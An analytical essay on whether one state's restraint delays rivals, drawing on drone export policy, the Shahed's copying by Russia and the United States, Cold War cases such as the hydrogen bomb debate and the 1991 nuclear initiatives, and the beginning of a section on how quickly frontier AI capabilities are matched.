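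A reasonable guess is that an American refusal to sell armed drones after 2011 delayed a country that could pay and was willing to buy from China by zero to three years. Refusals before 2011 could have caused longer delays, because buyers had almost no other supplier. Israel sold more drones than the United States between 2005 and 2012, but only 11 of the 439 drones shipped worldwide in the early 2010s were armed.

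American refusals delayed countries longer when they could not buy drones from China instead. Taiwan could hardly buy them from Beijing, and it waited until November 2020 for American approval. Horowitz and his colleagues conclude that American policy put democratic allies at a disadvantage without stopping the spread. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) still listed Eastern European countries among those that had struggled to get the best American drones.

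The delay was also much longer for a Reaper than for a basic armed drone. The UAE had Chinese drones by 2014, but the State Department did not approve its purchase of 18 of the newer MQ-9Bs, for about $3 billion, until November 2020, and Reuters included the UAE in the same 2025 list. That difference in quality matters more for some uses than for others. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale in June 2019, after only about three years, whereas Iraq had used its Chinese drones for more than 260 strikes on Islamic State. *Proliferated Drones*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly judges that the United States can slow the spread of stealth, protected communications and advanced autonomy, but that basic drone technology is already too widespread to stop.

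Zenko and Kreps favoured tighter limits partly because they thought even basic armed drones would be destabilising. A government that would not risk a pilot might send a drone across a disputed border or use one against a separatist movement. If they are right about the danger, withholding only the best models does little to reduce it.

By refusing to sell armed drones, the United States also lost some control over how other countries used them. Its 2015 export policy required buyers to obey international law and not to use drones for unlawful force or surveillance against their own people. Washington could cut off spare parts and ammunition if they broke these terms. China attached relatively few conditions, so a partner that switched to a Chinese drone got a weapon a little later and with fewer limits on its use.

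### Turkey, from refused buyer to leading seller

By 2014, the United States had refused repeated Turkish requests for large drones. Turkey kept building its own, and by 2021 it had overtaken China as the world's largest supplier of military drones, according to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024). All six countries that first acquired military drones in 2022 bought Turkey's armed Bayraktar TB2.

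If the refusals pushed Turkey into this business, they made armed drones available to dozens of other countries sooner and may have sped up the spread overall. CNAS takes roughly this view, arguing that American adherence to the missile rule led to Chinese and Turkish competition. The Turkish part of the claim is hard to prove, because Turkey already had about 24 types of drone in use or development by 2014, including four combat models. It might have become an exporter even if the United States had sold it Reapers.

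The argument is similar for China. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites a count of 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries over about ten years. Chinese manufacturers improved their drones using lessons from these customers, and Serbia and Pakistan said they would use their purchases to start their own programmes. American sales to Iraq or the UAE would have deprived China of some early customers, but China had begun developing armed drones without them.

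### After Washington relaxed the rule

On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they flew no faster than 800 kilometres an hour. The change covered the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). The Biden administration kept the change. On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of piloted fighter aircraft (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). According to Reuters, this made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper-type drones.

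American sales did not jump in the first three years after 2020, as they should have if the missile rule had been the main obstacle. CNAS counts 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, which is five or six sales. Some countries may have stopped asking because they already had good enough drones. Others, like Qatar, asked and waited, which suggests that Washington's caution about particular customers outlasted the rule.

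Meanwhile the total trade grew quickly. African countries received about two military drone transfers a year, armed or unarmed, from 1995 to 2019 and nearly 13 a year from January 2020 to September 2023. The American policy change can't explain this growth, despite the timing, because the United States sold so few drones. CNAS points instead to Turkey's fast deliveries and to the publicity its drones got in Libya, Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in 2020.

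### Price, demand and reluctant buyers

Price may explain some of the Chinese drone sales that seem to result from American refusals. Chinese drones cost much less than American ones. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) describes how they came to dominate the export market despite being technically inferior. Some customers might have chosen them even if Washington had been willing to sell, in which case the refusal did not delay their acquisition of armed drones.

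Rising demand is a second explanation. Loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it, have existed since the late 1980s, but CNAS finds that they attracted significant international interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020. Most armed forces had not wanted them much until they saw them work, even though no supplier had been withholding them.

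Some countries would have gone without armed drones under any American policy. Zenko and Kreps list several obstacles besides export controls. American-style strikes need good intelligence, satellite links and, for distant targets, foreign airfields. In Germany, public opposition held back a government that could have afforded the technology. Anyone who credits American restraint for such cases will overestimate its effect.

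### The forecast that advanced drones would spread slowly

Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, expected drone warfare to spread slowly whatever exporters did. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft. They argued that the know-how was hard to acquire, a point they later made about stealth fighters, and that drone warfare needs organisations and infrastructure that take years to build.

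*Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), Gilli and Gilli's summary of their argument in The Diplomat, gives France as an example. French governments had funded attempts to imitate American and Israeli long-range surveillance drones since the late 1990s, but every attempt failed, and in 2013 France decided to buy Reapers. They wrote that Turkey had not managed to build its own version of the 20-year-old Predator, and that without communications satellites, most countries could not fly drones much beyond 100 kilometres. Iraq had carried out drone strikes, but the first one killed Iraqi soldiers. Terrorists, they added, would get better value from mortars and car bombs.

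They were wrong about Turkey, which became the leading exporter within about five years. They also wrote that interstate wars fought with drones were not viable in the near future, but four years later Azerbaijan used armed drones against Armenian tanks and artillery. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann likewise predicted in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016) that drones would not decide wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down.

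The forecast has been more accurate for the most advanced drones. Kreuzer's *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* revisited predictions based on adoption-capacity theory after ten years and found that large strategic drones had spread little, while smaller tactical ones had spread widely. Ukraine has a very strong incentive to match Russia's military-grade drones, but CNAS (2024) found that it had not been able to do so fully because these drones depend on specialised military technology.

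In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Gilli and Gilli and three co-authors still argued that the contest between hiding and finding continues in air warfare. This can be true even if drones spread fast, because a weapon that is easy to obtain can still lose much of its effect once opponents learn to jam it or shoot it down. But their argument is about how much drones change wars, and it doesn't make the prediction about how quickly countries would get drones any more accurate.

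### Small drones in Ukraine

Small, short-range drones have become central to the war in Ukraine since 2022, though Gilli and Gilli had set them aside as unimportant for international stability. Soldiers drop grenades from commercial quadcopters and fly small racing-style drones into vehicles and trenches, steering through a camera on the drone. The targets are often only a few kilometres away, so the crews don't need satellites, distant airfields or large ground stations, the infrastructure that was supposed to slow the spread of drone warfare.

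Drones have also spread rapidly outside Ukraine. According to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*, the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, and the number of non-state groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six to 91. These groups evidently find cheap commercial drones a good enough alternative to mortars or car bombs.

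Refusing to sell drones to armies does little to delay their military use when soldiers and volunteers can buy them as ordinary customers. DJI, the Chinese company that makes many of the world's commercial drones, opposes military use of its products, but Ukrainian forces continue to adapt its Mavic drones for combat.

New uses of drones have given only a short lead in the war in Ukraine. CNAS (2024) found in a June report that Ukraine had consistently pioneered them, but that Russia had adapted quickly and expanded production in a way Ukraine could not match. Richer Western forces were slower to change, and Kunertova notes that they had largely operated without dedicated small-drone units or small armed drones. Nobody had denied them the technology, but they had organised their air forces around a few expensive aircraft. Ukraine's experience gave them a reason to reconsider.

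### From the Shahed to the Geran and LUCAS

Iran learned to build armed drones partly by copying other countries' aircraft. Its first, the Karrar of 2010, was derived from a Western target drone, and after bringing down an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011 it built aircraft of the same shape, according to New Lines Institute's *As Drones Proliferate, Authoritarian Regimes Profit*. Larger powers were copying Iranian drones within about a decade.

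The Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven drone with triangular wings that flies to a programmed location and explodes. Iran launched several in a public exercise in December 2021. Russia began firing Iranian-made Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022, calling them Geran-2, and then built its own at a factory in Tatarstan with Iranian help. The United States developed its own version, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS.

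| Event | Date | Months after Iran's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Russia first uses Iranian-made Shaheds | September 2022 | 9 |
| Russian-made Gerans appear in Ukraine | July 2023 | 19 |
| The Pentagon displays LUCAS | July 2025 | 43 |
| American forces deploy LUCAS in the Middle East | December 2025 | 48 |

American forces first used LUCAS in combat at the end of February 2026, against Iran.

The United States took more than twice as long as Russia to produce a version of the drone, despite having far more money and engineers. But Russia urgently needed the drones, because its war was using up missiles faster than it could replace them, and Iran was willing to supply both finished drones and the means to make them. If Iran had refused, Russia would have had to design its own cheap long-range drone, which might have spared Ukraine a year or more of attacks on this scale. That is a guess, since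 the same urgency would have pushed Russia's engineers to find another design.

Iranian secrecy could not have denied the United States any essential technology. American companies could have built a slow, cheap, one-way drone decades earlier, but the armed forces preferred more capable weapons. Russia's Shahed attacks on Ukraine showed what large numbers of cheap drones could do and gave the United States a reason to build one. Had Iran and Russia not used the Shahed, the United States might have waited years longer.

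Iran has also supplied Shahed and Ababil drones to Tajikistan and to armed groups including Hezbollah and the Houthis. The MTCR does little to prevent this because Iran is not a member, and even a member could treat the Shahed as a Category II system, since its warhead weighs only about 50 kilograms. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, which covers 2025, notes that better guidance and engines are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. These drones are closer than the Reaper to what the MTCR's drafters had in mind in 1987, but the drafters' payload threshold puts the Reaper in a stricter category than the Shahed.

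## Historical cases of one state holding back a weapon

The United States had drones but refused to sell them. States have less often refused to build, test or keep a weapon. Five such cases since 1969 are well documented. In 1950, President Truman rejected a proposal for American restraint on the hydrogen bomb. Historians have studied that proposal more closely than the five later cases, and it is the only one of the six for which anyone has worked out when things would have happened if the decision had gone the other way.

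### The 1949 case against the hydrogen bomb

In the autumn of 1949, weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, American officials secretly debated whether to rush the development of a hydrogen bomb, which would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The committee opposed an all-out effort, and none of the eight members present dissented (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

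In 1949, six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee wrote that the hydrogen bomb, then called the super, might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever build one. A concerted American effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade. If the Soviet Union did build and use one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also argued that an American super would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that demonstrating one would show everyone that such a weapon was feasible. The six hoped that American restraint would set an example.

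The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb and invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country could not be sure its bomb worked until it had tested one, and other countries would probably detect the test.

The committee proposed only a narrow restraint. It also recommended producing more fissile material, developing more tactical atomic weapons and testing "boosting", which uses a small fusion reaction to make a fission bomb more efficient. American scientists would therefore have kept learning about fusion.

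McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described in The New York Review of Books how the advice failed. Secretary of State Dean Acheson couldn't see why Moscow would follow an American example, and Bundy found that Oppenheimer and his colleagues never gave a solid reason why it would. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that a unilateral decision not to develop the weapon would not prevent its development elsewhere. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, Truman asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead.

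In 1945 Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, wrote that scientists could at most "retard its completion by some years" (quoted in Galison and Bernstein 1989). His remark bears on when the Soviet Union would build the weapon, which is a separate question from whether it could.

### York's alternative worlds

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. His Scientific American article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) compared the actual dates with those of two imaginary worlds, and his book *The Advisors* (1976) developed the argument. In both worlds the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and acts as it really did at least until August 1953, when it tested a bomb of about 400 kilotons that drew part of its energy from fusion. York did not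 count this as a superbomb, because it was less powerful than the largest American fission bomb, tested in November 1952.

| Event | Actual world | "Most probable" world | "Worst plausible" world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test of a partly fusion bomb | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
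| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

The American dates are based on the assumption that the United States would have detected the August 1953 test and started a crash programme at once. The actual programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first superbomb test, so at the same pace a programme begun in August 1953 would have reached that point in the spring of 1956. York thought the work would probably have gone faster, because by then the United States would have had better computers, results from its boosting tests and wider political support.

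York's later date for the Soviets rests on what their designers learned from the American Mike test of November 1952. They learned from it that a much better design existed, and York thought the radioactive fallout might have given them clues to that design. Without Mike, he thought they would have needed some more years.

In York's most probable world, American restraint delays the Soviet superbomb by one to three years and the American one by about three, and the United States still tests first. In the worst plausible world, restraint does not delay the Soviet superbomb, and the two countries test within a few months of each other. York argued that even this would not have upset the nuclear balance, because it takes several years to go from a first test to a large stockpile, the United States had more production capacity, and it would have had its 500-kiloton fission bomb in the meantime.

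Restraint does little harm to the American position because the United States resumes work as soon as the Soviet Union shows progress. The United States would have fallen much further behind if it had waited for a fixed period, or until it saw a finished Soviet superbomb. Resuming work this early also limits the benefit of restraint, since in the most probable world the American superbomb test of 1955 or 1956 gives Soviet designers the stimulus they had lacked. York did not estimate how long they would have taken if the United States had continued to abstain.

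His plan depended on detection, but the American system for detecting distant nuclear tests was barely ready in time for the first Soviet atomic bomb. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), the US government had no information about Soviet work on fusion weapons before August 1953. A president who held back would have had to tell Congress for three and a half years that he didn't know what the Soviets were doing.

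Bundy accepted York's technical argument but not the political one. He wrote that no president could have escaped severe damage if the Soviets had appeared to make a breakthrough after he chose to abstain. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the options in front of him, but that a better option would have been to propose a ban on thermonuclear tests, as Fermi and Rabi had suggested. The ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet territory and would have let both sides continue theoretical work. Neither government ever raised the idea with the other.

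### What Soviet records changed

York had very little Soviet evidence when he wrote. Records and memoirs that appeared after the late 1980s support one part of his argument and weaken another.

The hydrogen bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 was not the equal of Mike, the American device tested in November 1952. Supporters of Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb often cited the interval between those two tests to say that the Soviet Union had been only ten months behind. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares tests of corresponding designs and finds a gap of three years, as Herbert York had.

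Moscow also reacted quickly to American decisions. Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist with access to the presidential archive, reports in his 1996 history *The Race Accelerates* that within four days of Truman's order, the committee in charge of the Soviet bomb discussed speeding up work on the hydrogen bomb. A government decree followed on 26 February 1950. A month after the Mike test, Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, demanded "every effort" from its scientists. In March 1954, reports of Bravo, a larger American test, convinced Soviet designers that an effective method existed. They found their own version of it within about two months and tested it in November 1955. Neither of York's imaginary worlds includes a Bravo test in 1954.

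But the same records undermine his suggestion about fallout. Holloway concludes that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. A group of theorists had been studying fusion weapons since 1946, although American secrets from the spy Klaus Fuchs and others had prompted that interest. The designers had begun looking for a better type of bomb in 1952, before Mike, and around the end of 1953 they gave up their main approach, which had been leading nowhere. They might then have found the answer within a year or so of when they did, even without Bravo. That would put the delay at the low end of York's range or below it.

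Soviet testimony gives much less support to the hope that Moscow would have stopped too. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist behind both Soviet designs and later a dissident, dismissed Fermi and Rabi's idea in his memoirs. He thought Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity and pressed on either way. Stalin's distrust of the Baruch Plan, described in a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, supports his view. But Stalin died in March 1953. In York's best outcome, the super would have arrived late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms limits, to deal with it, though York gave this much less than an even chance.

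### Nixon gives up biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence. He extended the ban to toxins three months later, and the army destroyed its stocks by 1973. American field trials in the Pacific had suggested that the weapons could kill over very large areas, but commanders did not much want them because their effects were slow and depended on the weather, and because the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Advisers such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also warned that perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction would show poorer countries how to threaten the United States.

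In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its programme in secret, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height in the 1980s it employed an estimated 60,000 people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat until 1992, when President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility.

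Moscow would probably have expanded the programme whatever Nixon did. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how leading molecular biologists persuaded the government around 1972 that genetic engineering would have military uses. The biologists' field had suffered badly under Stalin, and military money was a way to rebuild it. On this account, American restraint did not delay the Soviet programme.

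Soviet officials may not have seen the American renunciation of biological weapons as restraint. A laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, and many of them assumed that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found that the programme had ended. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has reported that American intelligence had fed Moscow false hints of a continuing secret programme. The effect of these hints is disputed, but they are unlikely to have reduced Soviet suspicion.

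Any effect is more likely to be found in other countries. The US renunciation made the Biological Weapons Convention possible, and few governments have pursued biological weapons since, though Iraq and South Africa did. Meselson and others had most wanted to delay this spread to other countries, but nobody can say how many more would have tried if the United States had continued to signal that the weapons were valuable.

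### The neutron bomb, 1978

A neutron bomb is a small fusion weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. NATO planners wanted it for use against Soviet tank crews in West Germany. Critics called it a weapon that killed people and spared property. After months of protest in Europe, President Carter deferred production on 7 April 1978. He said his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint in conventional and nuclear arms.

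The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied within weeks that his country would not produce neutron bombs unless the United States did. He gave up little by this, because NATO was the side worried about massed tanks and the weapon was much less useful to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union made no visible concession on the forces Carter cared about and continued to deploy its new SS-20 missiles.

France announced in 1980 that it had tested a neutron bomb. China started work in 1977 and tested a successful design in 1988, according to Jonathan Ray's 2015 history of the Chinese programme. Both programmes began before Carter's decision, which withheld no important secret. American scientists had conceived the weapon in the late 1950s, and the army had briefly deployed a version on a defensive missile in 1975. Both countries would probably have finished about when they did even if Carter had gone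 ahead.

Neither France nor China fielded the weapon. By the time China had a working design, its relations with Moscow were improving and it had less need to stop Soviet tanks. France dropped its plans as the Cold War ended. The case is a complete failure of restraint if measured by which states acquired the technology, but almost none deployed it, mostly for reasons unconnected with Carter.

His own restraint didn't last either. He approved production of some components in October 1978, and President Reagan ordered complete weapons in August 1981.

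### Gorbachev stops testing, 1985–87

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

The Reagan administration gave several reasons for refusing to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. It wanted to test new warheads and check old ones, and some research for its planned missile defences needed nuclear explosions. It said the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and could easily pause. It also doubted that it could detect small explosions. In 1986 Gorbachev responded to this doubt by letting American scientists from a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, place seismometers near the main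 Soviet test site, but the administration continued testing.

The moratorium almost certainly did little to slow the American programme, which went ahead much as its managers had planned. It may still have had some effect on domestic politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union also held back, though it dropped the measure before that autumn's summit in Reykjavik. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another halt. This time Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, and the United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since September of that year.

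By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States was building no new warheads, so the six or seven years between Gorbachev's first halt and the American one are a poor measure of how long one state's restraint takes to influence another. Khrushchev got a faster response in 1958. He stopped testing in March, resumed after about six months because Britain and the United States had carried on, and then joined them in an informal pause that lasted until 1961. Public alarm about radioactive fallout was strong in the West at the time, whereas by 1985 both sides were testing underground, which released much less fallout.

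### Bush and Gorbachev withdraw short-range weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missile warheads, about 2,000 in total. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines in peacetime. He asked Moscow to do the same but did not wait for an agreement. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts and went further in some areas, including a halt to nuclear testing. Bush and Yeltsin each announced more reductions the following January. These pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

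The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 removed thousands of nuclear weapons from deployment within a few years, far faster than a treaty could have. By May 1992 Russia had brought the tactical warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan back to its own territory.

Both leaders badly wanted this result. A failed coup in August had raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and the republics that held parts of it were leaving the union. The American weapons had lost most of their purpose because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and many had too short a range to hit much beyond a reunified Germany and its democratic neighbours. Moscow would probably have had to collect its scattered warheads anyway. Bush's announcement let Gorbachev do so as an equal of the United States, and sooner than if they had negotiated over numbers and inspections.

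The initiatives included no verification. American officials have since accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises, and most outside estimates put its stockpile at between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, several times as many as the United States has. Moscow matched the American cuts quickly while it suited them, but nothing held Russia to the last part of the bargain once it came to see these weapons as useful against NATO's stronger conventional forces.

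### The anti-satellite pledge, 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile, scattering debris through busy orbits. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) cites a count of 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968, which produced more than 6,300 pieces of debris. The State Department pointed out that many parties could verify compliance, since such a test is hard to hide from anyone who tracks satellites.

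The United States gave up little by making the promise. The Carnegie Endowment observed that the country relies on satellites more than others do and so gains most from orbits free of debris. The United States had shot down a satellite in 2008 with a modified missile-defence interceptor, and since the Cold War it had never said it meant to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon. The wording also allows the country to develop such a weapon and test it without hitting a satellite.

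Canada joined the ban on anti-satellite (ASAT) missile tests in May 2022, followed by New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By November 2023, 37 countries, including the United States, had made the commitment, according to Secure World Foundation's *SWF Releases Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments* (2023). In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed such commitments by 155 votes to nine. China and Russia voted against and India abstained, SpaceNews (2023) reported.

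Russia, China and India, which have not joined the pledge, are the only countries besides the United States that have carried out destructive anti-satellite missile tests, according to the Secure World Foundation. The pledge has spread among states that had never carried out such a test, and most of them had no plans to. It can't have delayed the three that matter most, because they had already shown that their missiles work. If it delays anyone, it will be some future fifth country, by making a first test more embarrassing. A few years without a test would be weak evidence that the pledge works, because these tests are rare. Eleven years passed between the American test of 2008 and the next one, India's in 2019.

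### Do programmes react to rivals or run by themselves?

People who disagree about these cases usually disagree about why states arm. Some think, in line with Jervis's security dilemma, that each side arms in response to the other. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, called this an "action-reaction phenomenon" in a 1967 speech about the superpowers.

The other view is that weapons programmes continue mainly because of domestic interests. Laboratories want to finish what they have started, armed services want budgets, and politicians want factories kept open. Harold Brown, one of McNamara's successors, said of the Soviets in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". American spending on strategic forces had fallen for much of the previous decade, while the Soviet missile force grew rapidly.

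The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson had combined both causes in a simple equation in the 1930s. For a leader with arsenal x and a rival with arsenal y:

yearly change in y = kx − ay + g

Here k measures how strongly the rival reacts to the leader, a is the drag from the cost of the rival's own arsenal, and g is everything else that pushes it to arm. If the leader keeps x steady, the rival's arsenal stops growing when it reaches (kx + g) / a. The table uses invented numbers to compare two rivals with the same drag, a = 0.5.

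| | Rival that mostly reacts | Rival that mostly drives itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction, k | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Domestic push, g | 10 | 40 |
| Rival's arsenal if the leader has 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rival's arsenal if the leader cuts to 50 | 60 | 90 |

While the leader stays at 100, the two rivals look identical. The leader can learn which one it faces only by changing its own forces while everything else stays the same, and in 1991 nearly everything else changed at the same time.

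The cases partly support both views. Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began before Truman's decision and would have continued without it, but the Soviets changed its pace within days of American moves. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista suggested an explanation in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988). He argued that new American weapons tended to start with scientists and officers, who then sought support higher up. In the centralised Soviet system, such proposals seldom got far until leaders saw a foreign development and ordered a response. If so, American restraint on a new weapon could have slowed the Soviet Union considerably, while Soviet restraint would have slowed the United States much less. The American tests of 1985 to 1987 are consistent with this.

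States react to what they believe their rivals are doing, and many Soviet officials believed that the American biological weapons programme was continuing. The Soviet expansion is therefore not a fair test of how Moscow would have responded to restraint that it could see. Domestic momentum might have produced the expansion anyway, given how keen the biologists were.

### Osgood's graduated steps

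The psychologist Charles Osgood designed a strategy for getting a suspicious rival to respond. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state using it starts with a small concession and makes the next ones larger if the rival responds. Osgood set rules for how to do this:

- Announce each step in advance, as part of a stated policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to respond without specifying how.
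- Carry out the step on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and continue for some time without an answer.
- Choose steps that the rival can check.
- Never give up the ability to retaliate, and answer any attempt to exploit a concession firmly but without escalating.

The rules are meant to deal with the suspicion Sakharov described. One concession can look like a trick, but a series of them, each delivered as promised, is harder to dismiss as one. Because each step is small, a state that misjudges its rival loses little.

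Supporters of unilateral restraint usually cite the events of 1963. On 10 June President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev praised the speech and let Soviet citizens read it in full, and over the summer the two governments exchanged further small gestures. On 5 August they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it broadly supported the strategy. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold found similar support in laboratory games, played mostly by students for small stakes. Players who announced cooperative moves and then kept their word drew more cooperation from partners than players who did not.

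The 1963 case is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sides had finished large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could continue underground, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Gorbachev's moratorium followed most of Osgood's rules. He announced it in advance, renewed it even though the United States had not reciprocated, and let foreigners monitor it, but he got nothing comparable in return while it lasted. Osgood's method can persuade a rival that the other side is sincere, but the Reagan administration had reasons to test that did not depend on Gorbachev's sincerity.

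The strategy is also a poor fit for a weapon that doesn't yet exist. A state with 1,000 warheads can withdraw 100 and wait for a reply, but it can't divide the first test of a hydrogen bomb into smaller steps. The closest equivalent is York's scenario, in which the United States holds back from one weapon, continues related research and is ready to start at once if its rival moves.

### When rivals matched restraint

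The five cases of actual restraint differ in whether rivals could see the restraint, how much the weapon was worth to the state that held back, and whether the main rivals wanted to stop. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Visible to rivals? | Value to the state holding back | Did main rivals want to stop? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Barely | Low | No | Moscow signed a treaty and secretly expanded |
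| Neutron bomb, 1978 | Partly | Disputed | Moscow had little use for it; France and China did | Moscow made a cheap promise; France and China continued |
| Nuclear tests, 1985 | Yes | Moderate | No | None until 1992 |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Partly | Low | Yes | Matched in eight days |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Low | No | 36 states joined, but none that had carried out such a test |

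Whether a rival also held back seems to have depended mostly on whether it already wanted to. In 1991 Moscow matched cuts that neither side could fully check, because it wanted those weapons back under guard. In 1985 it offered a halt to nuclear tests that seismometers could confirm, and Washington declined because it wanted to keep testing. Visible restraint is probably still necessary when the rival is undecided, as the biological case suggests, but it doesn't make a rival want to stop.

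Restraint is easier when a weapon has low military value, because the first state gives up little and its rival often has little use for the weapon either. This was not enough to secure Soviet restraint on biological weapons, which Soviet planners and scientists valued even though American commanders did not.

The matching restraint in 1991 also coincided with the end of the Cold War, and five cases with one clear success cannot show which condition was responsible. Even that success involved weapons both sides already had. None of the five is a good example of a leading state delaying a rival's first acquisition of a new weapon by setting an example. The best estimate of that effect is still York's, which is hypothetical because the restraint never took place.

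The sample is biased as well. Governments give up weapons they don't much want, so almost all the recorded cases involve weapons of little value to the state that renounced them. Rivals are more likely to match a small sacrifice, so the record probably overstates how readily they would follow if a state gave up something valuable. Researchers also hear about restraint mainly when a president announces it. They miss cases in which an agency quietly drops a design and no other country ever thinks of it, even though restraint has fully succeeded in those cases.

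Some of the bias runs the other way and makes rivals look less likely to follow restraint. Leaders often turn to unilateral steps because negotiations have stalled, as Gorbachev did in 1985, and a rival that will not negotiate is unlikely to follow an example. If he had faced a government closer to stopping, he might have signed a treaty with it, and the case would not be on this list.

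## Measurements of how quickly frontier AI capabilities are matched

Historians waited decades for the records that dated Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb, but outsiders can compare Chinese and American frontier AI models on the same tasks within days of release. New estimates of the imitation lag therefore appear almost every month. In 2026 they ranged from a few weeks to a year, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag.

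All of these lags were measured while American developers kept releasing better models, so none is an estimate of the time that restraint would buy.

### From scores to months

The simplest method is to count the months a follower takes to match a leading model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to surpass it came out 14 months later, in May 2024.

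A single benchmark soon stops being useful because strong models get nearly everything right. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

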